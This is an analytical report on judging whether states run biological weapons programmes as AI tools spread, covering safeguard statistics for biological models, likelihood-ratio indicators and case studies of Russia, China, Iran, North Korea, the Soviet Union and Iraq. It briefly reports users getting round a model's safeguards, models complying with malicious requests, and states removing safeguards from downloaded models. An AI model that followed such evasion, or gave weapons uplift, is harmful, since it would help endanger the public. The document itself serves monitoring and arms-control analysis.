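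RAND's list of publications by Adeline E. Williams includes a newer method, *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design* (2026). According to its subtitle, it assesses the risks of using AI to modify selected capabilities of viruses. Assessing a task may be more useful for studying a state than assessing a tool, because a state can choose whichever tool works. But an assessment of that task would not cover toxins, production or delivery.

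Ratings of single tools also miss the effect of combining them. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, could take the first steps in operating specialised biological tools. A tool that only experts could run when the index team scored it might therefore be easier to use now, even if the tool hasn't changed. RAND plans to keep the scores current through a continuously updated observatory. Its public site will show summaries, while trusted government users will get the detailed assessments, so most outside analysts won't be able to check the individual ratings.

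Bengio and colleagues cite a survey that found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 biological AI tools. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI development, reports nearly the same share in *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, 3.2% of 1,196 models, most of them released since September 2024. Its researchers searched academic databases for papers, used language models to extract the details and checked every reported safeguard by hand. They found safeguards in 95% of the leading general-purpose language models but only 1.4% of the other models.

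Many of these models do nothing that needs safeguards, so the low figure is less alarming than it looks. It also depends on what developers chose to document, and the researchers did not test whether the safeguards worked. The count hardly matters when the user is a state, because most safeguards are meant to stop outsiders from misusing a tool, and a government with skilled programmers and its own copy of a model can often remove them.

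### Hands-on skill and organisation

Some scholars doubt that better tools of any kind would do much for a weapons programme. Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who wrote *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), have argued that past programmes depended heavily on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by working beside someone who has it. A scientist may follow a published method exactly and still fail because the authors did not mention a habit they no longer noticed.

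On this argument, organisation also matters because much of this skill belongs to teams. Colleagues learn to recognise each other's mistakes, and they lose some of that ability when managers split them up. Secrecy makes learning harder because staff cannot discuss problems freely with outsiders, or even with other departments. A state can therefore buy excellent equipment, hire well-qualified people and still get poor results. If this is right, analysts who judge capability from spending will tend to overestimate it.

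In a short article for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, Vogel applies the argument to AI. She considers AI a possible concern for weapons development but thinks the possibility "remains distant". She also points out that AI systems work with information that someone has put into words or numbers. An analyst who uses AI to assess a foreign programme will therefore learn little about its staff's practical skill or its leaders' intentions.

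Others think AI is weakening this barrier. Some argue that lack of information held back past programmes more than Vogel allows. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, wrote that language models such as GPT-4 could already provide information that might have allowed some historical weapons efforts to succeed. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, went further and concluded that existing models could guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues take a middle position, that models can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge, for instance by analysing a video of an experiment and suggesting what went wrong.

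The other version is that machines can do the work themselves. A robot does not need hands-on experience if someone can specify every movement. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a program written by an OpenAI model directed a robot to assemble DNA correctly. They also describe a separate robotic system that grew cells about as well as people did by hand. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had contributed to new laboratory work, according to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025).

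The trial with 153 novices supports Vogel's side, since people with a capable assistant still struggled with laboratory work. But it used models from mid-2025, and better ones have appeared since. The robot experiments support the reply, but they involved narrow tasks in laboratories that experts had already equipped. That is a serious limitation for a small group in a rented room, but a much weaker objection for a state, which can afford both the robots and the experts.

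A state with a large drug industry already has plenty of tacit knowledge. China's drug-licensing deals suggest that many of its scientists know how to make difficult biology work reliably. Any shortage of skill in a Chinese weapons programme would more likely be in the parts that no civilian industry practises. AI may help least with those parts, because models have little published work on them to learn from. North Korea has a smaller civilian base, so the same AI assistant could make more difference there in the early stages.

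The part of the argument about organisations has held up better than the part about individual skill, mainly because nobody has tested it. One useful experiment would be to transfer a harmless production process between two sites, giving some teams the documents and an AI assistant, and others the documents and a visit from the original staff. If the teams with AI did as well as the others, Vogel and Ouagrham-Gormley's case would be much weaker for states. Until someone tries this, it is reasonable to assume that AI shortens design and troubleshooting for a competent state laboratory, and to treat larger claims about whole programmes as unproven.

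AI might also let a programme manage with fewer people. A smaller team leaves fewer traces, so monitors would have less to find even if AI did not improve the weapon.

### Assessments of Chinese models

There are few public assessments of Chinese models' biological abilities, and they measure different things. BlueDot (2025), an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, concluded that as of September 2025 Chinese language models had abilities comparable to American ones but far weaker safeguards. It reported that the Chinese models complied with 94% of malicious requests and the American ones with 8%. Those percentages measure willingness to answer, and "malicious requests" can include many subjects besides biology. Developers in both countries have released many models since then.

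For specialised tools, Epoch AI's database is more informative. The United States and China together account for most of its models, but the American share is larger among the 72 that the researchers considered notable. China's xTrimo, with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), is one of the largest models trained specifically for biology. The database depends on published papers, has developer information for only about 72% of its models, and has little on tools that drug companies keep private, so it cannot show which country is ahead.

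A Chinese state laboratory would not need a public model with weak safeguards, because the government could obtain an unrestricted version from a domestic developer. So the weaker safeguards are not a sign of hostile intent, though an analyst could easily misread them as one. They matter more for everyone else who can download the model, including governments with no advanced AI industry. An assessment of Iran or North Korea should therefore consider Chinese and American open models alongside anything those countries build.

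### Open models as a problem for monitoring

A new domestic biological model is a poor guide to whether a state is using AI for weapons work, because a state that builds no models may be using other people's free tools. The State Department's judgement about China implies this.

Estimates vary on how many biological AI tools are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained model. Bengio and colleagues say most are. In Epoch AI's database of 1,196 models, only about 23% have open weights, though 58% come with the code to run them and 46% with their training data. The estimates probably differ because the two groups counted different tools and defined "open" differently. A state needs only a few good models, and even the lower estimate means about 275 are open-weight.

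Adapting an existing model also takes fewer resources than building a new one. About one in five models in the database (253) were adapted from someone else's. The most commonly adapted is ESM-2, a family of protein models that at least 58 others are based on. The largest training runs for biology use roughly a hundredth of the computing power used to train leading language models, and the smallest need about a day on a single chip. Monitoring chip purchases would therefore reveal little. Epoch AI's researchers think the supply of good data limits progress more than computing power does.

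General-purpose models reduce the traces further. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its biological filters switched off. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model excelled at reproducing published biological AI tools. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that coding assistants have made computational biology more accessible by writing and correcting code. An institute that once had to advertise for a team of modellers may now need only one or two people and an assistant.

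How much outsiders can see depends on where the model runs. A company can examine the requests sent to a model on its own servers, as Anthropic did with the scientists who got round its safeguards, but no outside company sees the requests when an institute runs a downloaded model on its own computers. Guerra considers open-source biological tools and data more worrying than those that drug companies own, because the companies already restrict access. That restriction offers less protection against a state that can give orders to its own drug companies.

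A domestic model is not suspicious in itself. Universities produce the great majority of published biological models, and 29% of the models whose developers are known involve organisations from more than one country. A Chinese university that releases a protein model is doing what hundreds of others do. A domestic model is stronger evidence of weapons work if its makers had to collect unusual data for it, or if a military institute paid for it and then kept it private, although a vaccine project could explain either. Analysts can also look for traces of laboratories and their staff, which exist even when the software was free.

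## Choosing and weighing the indicators of weapons work

A state can download good biological design tools without leaving a record, so analysts have to look for other signs of what its scientists are doing. These signs, called indicators, are observable facts that make one explanation of a state's activity more or less likely. A useful indicator has to be visible from outside and much more likely under a weapons programme than under peaceful or defensive work. A leader's written order to build a weapon would settle the question, but outsiders almost never see one. Anyone can see a rise in the biotechnology budget, but budgets rise about as often without a weapons programme as with one.

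An observation's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if a weapons programme exists than if none does. Suppose 80% of states with a programme would omit a military laboratory from their yearly treaty declarations (CBMs), and 40% of states without a programme would too. The ratio is 80/40 = 2, so an omission doubles the odds that a programme exists. An observation with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however alarming it looks, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

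Finding nothing suspicious also has a likelihood ratio. In the same example, 20% of states with a weapons programme and 60% of states without one would declare the laboratory, so a declaration cuts the odds of a programme to a third of what they were. An empty search of public records rarely lowers the odds that much. If only one weapons programme in a hundred would appear in a public military tender, finding no such tender has a ratio of 0.99.

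The ratio also depends on what the analyst compares weapons work with. Suppose 60% of states with weapons programmes have a high-containment laboratory (one built to stop dangerous microbes escaping) on a military base, as do 50% of states with only a defensive programme and 5% of states with neither. The ratio is 12 when weapons work is compared with no military biology, but only 1.2 when it is compared with defensive work. Analysts who forget about defensive programmes will therefore overrate almost every military laboratory they find as evidence of weapons work.

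### A table of indicators

The table sorts indicators into four groups by ratio: very weak (close to 1), weak (up to about 2), moderate (2 to 5) and strong (more than 5). Nobody has measured these ratios, so the ratings are rough judgements that another analyst could reasonably change. The weapons-specific rows follow the American definition of a programme.

| Group | Indicator | Innocent explanation | Likely source | Strength | Effect of AI |
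|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General capacity | Higher state spending on biotechnology | Medicine, farming, industry | Budgets, fund records | Very weak | Weaker, because free tools cost almost nothing |
| General capacity | More papers on AI and biology | Growth of the whole field | Journals | Very weak | Weaker, as AI becomes routine in biology |
| General capacity | New biological design tools | University research, drug development | Papers, model releases | Very weak | New, but states can use foreign tools |
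| Military direction | The armed forces pay for biological research | Soldiers' health, protection against attack | Contracts, credits in papers | Weak | Little |
| Military direction | Officers run a civilian institute | Security rules, second careers | Staff records, company registers | Weak | Little |
| Military direction | A military institute pays for a design tool trained on unusual data and keeps it private | Vaccine or antidote work | Contracts, job advertisements | Moderate | New |
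| Secrecy and inconsistency | Missing or incomplete CBMs | Few staff, oversight | Declarations | Weak | Easier to check |
| Secrecy and inconsistency | A military site or past programme absent from CBMs | Defence secrecy, embarrassment | Declarations compared with images and histories | Moderate | Easier to check |
| Secrecy and inconsistency | A team stops publishing on one subject | Lost grant, patent, commercial contract | Journals | Weak | Weaker, because smaller teams publish less |
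| Weapons-specific activity | Work on agents or dispersal devices for use as weapons | Defensive tests can look similar | Defectors, intercepted messages | Strong | Harder to see at the design stage |
| Weapons-specific activity | Production with no matching peaceful need | Spare vaccine capacity | Images, trade records, inspections | Strong | Little |
| Weapons-specific activity | Training, doctrine or plans for using agents | Defensive exercises, speculative essays | Intelligence, leaked documents | Strong | Little |
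| Weapons-specific activity | Use or attempted use | Natural outbreak, accident, false accusation | Medical samples, independent laboratories | Strong, if the attribution is right | Little |

The facts that are easiest to observe are the weakest evidence of weapons work, and outsiders seldom see the strong evidence. Collecting many weak indicators may add little, because spending, papers and models all rise together when a country's biology sector grows. Ten independent observations with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each would give a useful combined ratio of about 2.6, but ten that rise together may be little better than one.

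AI most affects the general-capacity group of indicators, because states can use models that others have built. It has little effect on the evidence from buildings, production lines, military training or use, because a state that designs an agent on a computer still needs a place to make it.

AI can also help analysts compare declarations with other records, as supporters of the American verification proposal hope. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, warns that someone could modify the same algorithms to subvert both the treaty and the AI that monitors it. An indicator that a program draws from public records will probably become less useful once the monitored states know which records the program uses.

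### Combining several indicators

Likelihood ratios are useful mainly because an analyst can multiply them. The calculation uses odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't. Suppose an analyst starts by giving a state a 10% chance of having a weapons programme, or odds of 1 to 9. The analyst then learns three things:

- the army pays for research on toxins (ratio 1.5)
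- the state's declarations omit a military laboratory (ratio 3)
- a newspaper reports that the state is keeping the laboratory secret (ratio 2)

Multiplying 1.5 by 3 by 2 gives 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 9 to 9, a probability of 50%. This is correct only if the three observations are independent, meaning that if the analyst already knew whether a programme existed, learning one of them wouldn't make the others more likely. If the reporter only read the declarations and noticed the same omission, the newspaper story adds nothing, so the odds are 4.5 to 9, a probability of 33%. If the reporter also spoke to one new witness, the probability is somewhere between 33% and 50%.

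The starting probability matters at least as much as the evidence:

| Starting probability | Three independent observations | Last one repeats the second |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 8% |
| 10% | 50% | 33% |
| 30% | 79% | 66% |

Two analysts who agree about every piece of evidence can therefore reach very different conclusions because one was more suspicious to begin with. They should at least check whether that explains their disagreement.

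### Where the numbers could come from

Public counts allow a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio for a few indicators. About four in ten BWC members sent no declaration in 2024. Even if every state with a weapons programme failed to declare, a missing declaration would have a ratio of only about 2.5. The real figure is probably lower. The U.S. Department of State accuses two members, Russia and North Korea, of having offensive programmes. North Korea has sent nothing since 1990, but Russia declares every year. If half of states with programmes send no declaration, the ratio is 1.25. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and missing declarations may be rarer among states with large research sectors, which would raise the ratio. Still, the counts show that a missing declaration cannot be strong evidence.

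The starting probability is harder to estimate. Counting two accused states out of about 190 members suggests a base rate of around 1%, or 2% if the analyst adds China and Iran, about which the department has only concerns. But a large military power with a past programme belongs to a much smaller group that warrants more suspicion, and there is no agreed way to define that group. Using the count to test the department's accusations would also be circular, because the count assumes they are right.

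Past programmes can also supply ratios, though there are few, and historians know only about those that came to light. The remaining method is to ask specialists. This works better if each specialist gives a range for every indicator separately, before hearing the other specialists' estimates, because an expert who has already decided that a state is guilty tends to find each piece of evidence damning.

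Many analysts object, with good reason, that this gives false precision. If each of the three ratios in the example could be too high or too low by a factor of 1.5, the answer could be anywhere from 23% to 77%. A reader who sees "50%" may not realise that the inputs are guesses, and may trust the figure more than an admission that we don't know.

An analyst who writes "the pattern is deeply troubling" has combined evidence without showing how. If the analyst combines it numerically, a colleague can find the step that is wrong and easily see any double counting. Analysts should use such a calculation to check an argument, with a range for every input, and should never present its result as a measurement.

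### The American findings of 2025

The State Department's April 2025 compliance report is a good test for the table because it covers four states and gives some reasons for each verdict. It describes conduct in 2024, so readers should check whether a later edition has changed the findings.

| State | Finding | Main published evidence | Public reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme and is violating the BWC | Undeclared military laboratories, one of them under renovation | The work is biological defence |
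| North Korea | Has an offensive programme and is violating the BWC | Mostly statements about capability | A 1990 declaration that it had nothing relevant to report |
| China | Compliance concern, and too little information to judge whether it ended a past programme | Undeclared military toxin research and historical sites | It supports a complete ban on biological weapons |
| Iran | Compliance concern | Dual-use research at military-linked institutes, incomplete CBMs | It has no biodefence programme, only "some defensive studies" |

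### Russia and Sergiyev Posad

The best-documented site is a military laboratory complex at Sergiyev Posad, north-east of Moscow, where the Soviet army once worked on turning viruses into weapons. It is one of three centres of the Ministry of Defence's 48th Central Scientific Research Institute. In October 2024 the Washington Post reported a large expansion there, as the Kyiv Independent's *Satellite images show expansion at Soviet-era bioweapons lab in Russia* recounts. The Post's journalists compared two years of images from Google Earth and the satellite companies Maxar and Planet Labs, according to Charter 97's *WP* (2024). The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, quotes the Post's figures of ten new buildings totalling more than 250,000 square feet (about 23,000 square metres).

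Experts who studied the images thought that four of the buildings were high-containment laboratories. Euromaidan Press's summary of the *Washington Post* investigation lists their reasons. The buildings had an unusually large amount of air-handling equipment, and a tunnel connected them to what looked like a small power plant. Photographs taken during construction also showed one interior divided into compartments. All four outlets that reported these findings were repeating the *Post*'s work, so an analyst should count them as one source.

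The images are good evidence that Russia was building laboratories for very dangerous microbes, but much weaker evidence of their purpose. NTI's *Russian Biological Facility Build-up Underscores Need for Enhanced Transparency* points out that a laboratory designed to study a deadly pathogen may look identical to one that weaponises it. The Russian military did not hide the construction, and the institute's head, Sergei Borisevich, told the defence ministry's main newspaper in April 2024 that the site was the backbone of Russia's biological defence. The buildings alone are probably not much more likely under a weapons programme than under a defensive one, so their ratio is probably not far above 1.

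Borisevich's explanation conflicts with Russia's declarations. If the work is defensive, the declarations are the natural place to record it, but they have consistently reported "nothing new to declare" about biological defence research. The U.S. Department of State says they have never mentioned any of the defence ministry's sites. Military secrecy could explain the omission, especially in wartime, but Russia was leaving these sites out long before it invaded Ukraine. This contradiction is more informative than the number of buildings, and anyone with access to the declarations can check it.

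The Geopost's *Inside A Secret, Expanding Russian Lab Site With A Bioweapons Legacy* (2024), a reprinted investigation by the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, supports the satellite analysis with official video of the defence minister touring the complex in January 2024. The video shows an airlock and what may be a wastewater treatment tank. The ministry had removed the sound from one part of the tour.

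The reporters also found that the institute spent more on laboratory equipment in the last three months of 2021 than in the previous five years combined. These purchases show that the expansion began several months before construction and shortly before the full-scale invasion, but not why it began, since many governments were buying laboratory equipment during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Russian government classified its military procurement data from 2022, which ended this line of research. That decision is very little evidence about this institute, because it covered military purchases in general.

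A subcontractor's website called the project a "business center", which might have been a cover story or careless marketing. The institute's published papers and patents are more worrying. A molecular biologist in the United States who read some of them for RFE/RL saw no civilian need for part of the work, but that work could still be for defence, which is not a civilian purpose.

Some people with more information are confident. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the Soviet programme, told RFE/RL that Russia was "almost certainly" continuing to build biological weapons. He said that everyone in his informal group of about 50 specialists from 11 countries would agree, two or three with slight reservations. Andrew Weber, a former American defence official, said the public sanctions on the institute were "the tip of the iceberg" of much better intelligence. These opinions deserve weight, but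 the group's 50 opinions should not each get a separate ratio, because the specialists have largely read the same histories and spoken to the same former officials.

Western inspectors might have settled part of the question in the 1990s, when Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to inspect each other's sites. They visited nominally civilian laboratories but never the three military centres. Leitenberg calls this choice of sites an "extremely unfortunate mistake". He says the Western side could have asked to visit the military institutes but chose the civilian ones because a defector had told them exactly where to look in those.

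None of the published evidence about Sergiyev Posad involves AI. An analyst who monitored Russia only through its investment in AI-enabled biotechnology would have missed the most important site in the country.

### A secluded island, a toxin and a death in Irkutsk

Readers can practise separating the groups of indicators on newer reports about Russia. Ukraine's military intelligence service, HUR, alleged in 2026 that Russia was experimenting with dangerous pathogens for military purposes on an island in the Tver region. According to Euromaidan Press' *Intelligence*, HUR said that President Putin had ordered the centre's construction, that air-defence crews protected it, and that the authorities had closed the surrounding water to boats in 2023. HUR also suggested that an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in Russian cattle might have come from failed experiments. Nobody has independently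 verified these claims, and HUR belongs to a state at war with Russia.

In September 2026, RFE/RL's *A Secluded Russian Island May Hold Bioweapons Secrets* reported that the centre is affiliated with an institute accused of developing biological weapons for the Russian military. The Russian-language version, Радио Свобода's *Биологи в военной форме. Кто изучает вирусы на секретном острове*, attributes the claim about weapons work to Ukraine. It also reports that the centre was built from 2021 to 2025 and that a military man runs it.

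The journalists therefore strengthened the evidence of military direction, but the allegation of weapons work still comes from HUR and from existing suspicions about the parent institute. An analyst who counted HUR and RFE/RL as two separate sources for a weapons programme would repeat the mistake in the 50% calculation.

The evidence about the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's death in an Arctic prison in February 2024 belongs in the last group. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands jointly concluded that the cause was epibatidine, a toxin from South American poison dart frogs, and that the Kremlin was responsible. Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, describes their statement, and Giordano (2026), in *Breaking (Bad) Biotech*, notes that European allies presented the finding at the Munich Security Conference.

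If the five governments are right, Russia killed a prisoner with a toxin, and the BWC covers toxins. That would be a stronger indicator than anything visible at Sergiyev Posad, and good evidence that Russian officials were willing to break the ban. But it would be weak evidence that Russia has a large programme or that the new laboratories are part of one, because killing one prisoner takes only a tiny amount of toxin and a handful of people.

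In October 2026 someone died after an incident at a plague laboratory in Irkutsk. Euronews interviewed a bioweapons expert, Mirko Himmel, for *Death in Russian lab raises questions over bioweapon research* (2026). Accidents can happen wherever people handle dangerous bacteria, whatever the purpose, so without more detail the likelihood ratio for such a death is about 1. The death may still give investigators a reason to ask what the laboratory was doing.

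### China's toxin research and old sites

In 2024, Chinese military medical institutions carried out toxin and biotechnology research that American officials thought could have weapons uses. Some of China's military research concerns marine toxins, which its declarations don't mention. American officials also believe that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, with production at two facilities, in Beijing and Lingbao. China has submitted declarations every year since 1989 without identifying either site or admitting to any such programme.

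In the table, military funding of toxin research is weak evidence, but leaving the research out of the declarations makes it more suspicious. The inconsistency over the old sites is rated moderate, though it is mainly evidence about the past. A government that abandoned its weapons decades ago might still refuse to admit that it ever had them. The department says no available evidence shows that China destroyed or converted what it had. That is a reasonable complaint about openness, but a missing record of destruction is not evidence that the weapons still exist.

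The department's wording has changed. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the April 2024 edition was the first to raise marine toxins in public. That edition referred to "possible development of toxins for military purposes", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. The 2025 finding refers instead to "research of toxins for potential military purposes". The difference matters because Article I bans development and does not mention research. The 2025 finding also says China "previously engaged" in such activities, while the 2024 edition said it "continued to engage" in them.

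Officials did not explain the changes, and elsewhere in the 2025 report they still described toxin "research and development" in 2024, so the changes may be only editorial. They don't support a claim that American evidence against China was getting stronger. In March 2026 American intelligence agencies wrote that China "probably possesses" chemical and biological warfare capabilities that threaten the United States and its allies. Readers can't tell how much of this more serious-sounding judgement concerns biology, because the agencies combined the two kinds of weapon in one phrase.

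The judgement that China could probably use public AI tools for weapons-related work has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because almost any state with competent biologists and an internet connection could do the same. No other sentence in the biological findings mentions China's use of AI.

China's foreign ministry replies by stating its general support for banning biological weapons, but its published account of the treaty does not address the marine toxins or the two old sites. The two governments used to discuss such questions privately. According to The Washington Times (2021), they met every year from 2017 to 2019, but a later online meeting was planned and did not take place. The governments could have used those talks to test the innocent explanations, which can't be done with satellite images or counts of published papers.

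### Iran and North Korea

The evidence on Iran is similar in kind to the evidence on China, but Iran has declared much less. Since 2011 it has submitted only two declarations, in 2016 and 2021, and the U.S. Department of State considers both incomplete. Universities and research centres linked to Iran's armed forces have worked on bioregulators, natural substances that control processes in the body. These substances have medical uses and possible hostile ones. The department was also concerned about Iran's toxin research and its ability to produce material on demand.

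American officials admit that they struggle to separate some of Iran's permitted work from work that the treaty would ban, which means that the likelihood ratios are low. Their confidence that Iran still intends to do offensive research must therefore come from something they haven't published. Iran's earlier declarations said it had done some studies on identifying agents, protecting people and treating them. Fuller declarations would help to test this, as the department suggests. The finding predates the American and Israeli attacks of 2026, so some of the work may since have stopped.

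The department reaches its firmest verdict on North Korea, for which there is the least public evidence. It states that the country has a "dedicated, national-level" offensive programme and has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s. Most of the supporting details concern what North Korea could do. It can produce bacteria, viruses and toxins, and its State Academy of Sciences has reported using gene-editing technology, but many countries with no weapons programme could do the same.

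In a partnership treaty signed in June 2024, North Korea and Russia agreed to cooperate in scientific fields including biology and artificial intelligence. Countries often sign such agreements, so the text alone has a likelihood ratio near 1. But analysts can look for specific activities that might follow from it, such as joint institutes, staff exchanges or shipments of laboratory equipment. Each of these would be more informative than the treaty text, particularly if a Russian military institute took part.

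### Why the verdicts differ

The department's verdicts do not follow the states' capability in biotechnology. China has by far the largest biotechnology sector of the four states, yet the department gave it a milder verdict than North Korea. Ranking the states by spending, papers or models would have put China first.

Openness doesn't explain the difference either. Russia submits a declaration every year but is accused of a violation, while Iran, which has submitted two since 2011, is only considered a concern.

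Officials judge Russia and North Korea differently from China and Iran because they believe they have evidence of weapons-specific activity in the first two. Very little of that evidence is public. An outsider can assemble a serious case about Russia from the history, the undeclared military sites and the toxin finding, but has to rely mostly on the department's word about North Korea.

An official verdict can serve as an indicator, with a likelihood ratio that depends on how often the government has been right before. American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 were wrong, so that ratio shouldn't be set too high. An analyst who counts the verdict shouldn't also count the sanctions, expert comments and news stories that repeat it. For example, the sanctions the United States imposed on three Russian government bodies and four companies in May 2024 follow from the same intelligence as its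 verdict. They are useful to an outsider mainly because they name suppliers whose other contracts may be traceable.

### Applying the indicators to the United States

The same table applies to American activity. The US Army has high-containment laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and a Russian analyst could find many of the features there that Western experts saw at Sergiyev Posad. American officials would answer that the work is defensive, as Borisevich did about Sergiyev Posad. The important difference is that the United States declares its biodefence work in its CBMs, so others can compare the declarations with the buildings. The US finding that all its own activities comply with the treaty is still a self-assessment, and deserves no more weight than China's or Russia's.

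In June 2026 the strongest public allegation against the United States came from its own Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which said it had uncovered a secret network of 120 American-funded laboratories around the world, 40 of them in Ukraine, doing research on dangerous pathogens. Russia had used similar claims to justify its invasion of Ukraine.

Pandora Report is openly hostile to the director, Tulsi Gabbard, but its main criticisms concern documents that anyone can inspect. The evidence consisted of four slides, none from a finished intelligence assessment. One was a draft memo with unresolved comments, and another was an inaccurate map. The other two came directly from a Russian disinformation briefing. Ukraine's foreign and health ministries denied the allegations, and the United Nations had said in 2022 that it knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

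Even if the figure of 120 were correct, foreign funding for laboratories that study disease would still be a weak indicator, because governments pay for such work to detect outbreaks. The release contained no evidence of production, military plans or use. An analyst who treated the Russian briefing and the American announcement as independent sources would also have counted the same slides twice.

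## Testing the indicators against past programmes

Analysts can back-test their indicators by applying them to an old case as if nobody yet knew how it ended. They pick a date, list only what outsiders knew by then, rate that evidence and compare the result with what came out later. An indicator scores a hit if it pointed to a weapons programme that existed, a miss if it gave no sign of one that existed, and a false alarm if it pointed to one that didn't.

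### The Soviet Union

The Soviet Union signed the BWC in 1972 and ran the largest known biological weapons programme while the treaty was in force. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) uses declassified American papers to trace how evidence of an accident emerged. The first public clue came in October 1979, when a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported that a germ accident had killed people somewhere in the country. By early 1980 the newspaper had named the city of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), the month of April 1979 and the disease, anthrax. American agencies then rechecked their satellite images and intercepted messages from that spring and found signs of a serious accident, including roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19. They had held this evidence for months but saw little significance in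 it until they knew of the rumours.

In March 1980 the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* gave the agencies' view that there was a "high probability" of an active weapons programme at the site. Their main argument was that so many people could not have fallen ill unless the site held more anthrax than peaceful work required, which is the quantity test in Article I. The State Department accepted that the accident involved weapons stocks but dissented because it saw too little evidence that the site was still producing them.

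Soviet officials said people had eaten contaminated meat. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine the evidence, and he doubted the American explanation. Much of the evidence came second-hand from Soviet doctors, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The professor's account deserved little weight, because one resident of a large city could easily miss an outbreak that killed several dozen people in one district. In 1988 Meselson called the meat story "completely plausible", while the CIA called it a deception.

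The dispute over the outbreak, which killed at least 68 people, ended only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's new president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. In February 1992 he told President George H.W. Bush that the outbreak had come from an accident at a biological weapons site and that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Meselson took a team to the city that June and again in 1993. Meselson and colleagues (1994) reported in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military site, in line with the wind shortly before the outbreak. Livestock had died further along the same line.

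The American agencies correctly identified the source, but because deaths continued for nearly two months, they wrongly assumed that the later victims had eaten infected meat. Research from the 1950s, which investigators rediscovered in the 1990s, had shown that people can fall ill weeks after inhaling the spores. The agencies and Meselson also never agreed on how much anthrax had escaped. The agencies' estimates reached tens of kilograms, while Meselson put the amount at a gram or less, which was small enough to be consistent with defensive research.

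Even the Reagan administration, which accused Moscow of violations throughout the 1980s, underestimated the Soviet programme. In the early 1970s the Soviet government had begun moving weapons research into civilian institutes and founding new ones, under an organisation called Biopreparat, which looked from outside like part of the drug and vaccine industry. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a programme far larger than Western governments had assumed. Biopreparat's former deputy director, Ken Alibek, later moved to the United States and gave a fuller account.

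Analysts had watched the military sites, where they expected a weapons programme to be. Of the indicators in the table, Compound 19 showed military direction, secrecy and eventually a sign of weapons-specific activity. The civilian institutes showed only general capacity, which analysts had good reason to treat as weak evidence. Closer attention to Soviet spending on biology might have led them to the right buildings, but would not have shown which institutes made vaccines and which worked on weapons. Watching Compound 19 more closely would not have helped much either, because after the accident the Soviet government set up a new site in Kazakhstan. Outsiders learned the site's full extent only in 1995.

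Even after Yeltsin's admission, Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior official in Russia's defence ministry, denied in a 1998 interview that the military site was responsible. He said he had used mathematical modelling to compare three explanations, and that sabotage intended to discredit the institute scored highest.

### Iraq before 1991

American agencies knew before the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had a biological weapons programme, but they underestimated its size. Iraq later declared about thirty times as much agent as they had thought possible. The programme began inside the Iraqi Intelligence Service, according to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion.

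After the 1991 war, the UN Security Council sent inspectors to find and remove Iraq's banned weapons. Iraq told them that its biological work had consisted of ten people doing basic research and writing ten papers. The inspectors' best evidence against this came from import records, which the United Nations (1995) described in an April report to the Security Council. In 1988 alone, Iraq had bought nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient material used to grow bacteria. Iraq said the purchase was for hospitals, but its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the medium would have lasted almost two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years.

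Iraq called the order a one-off mistake. The inspectors then learned of further purchases in 1989 and 1990. They could find only 22 of the 39 tonnes. Iraq said that the rest had gone to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed it and the paperwork after the war. None had gone to hospitals in areas without riots. Iraq produced documents to show that a health ministry store had received the material, then admitted that officials had "recreated" the documents.

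Growth medium is an ordinary product, and a large order could have an innocent cause such as a clerical error. The evidence became strong because the inspectors knew how much Iraq's hospitals needed and could keep asking questions. Each failed explanation made an innocent purpose less likely.

They used the same approach at Al Hakam, a plant that Iraq said made animal feed. The buildings had costly safety features that a feed plant would not need. Iraq claimed the plant would be one of the largest of its kind in the world, but could not produce any public announcement of it. Iraq had also given a false destination for equipment bought for the site.

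Import records were a better guide to Al Hakam's purpose than at least one visit to the site. A 1994 inspection report concluded that the plant could not be used to make biological weapons, which infuriated some members of the team, according to a former inspector's account cited by CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons. That autumn, other inspectors tried to match everything Iraq had imported against what it could account for. Britain's Iraq Inquiry records that this review strengthened their suspicion of the plant.

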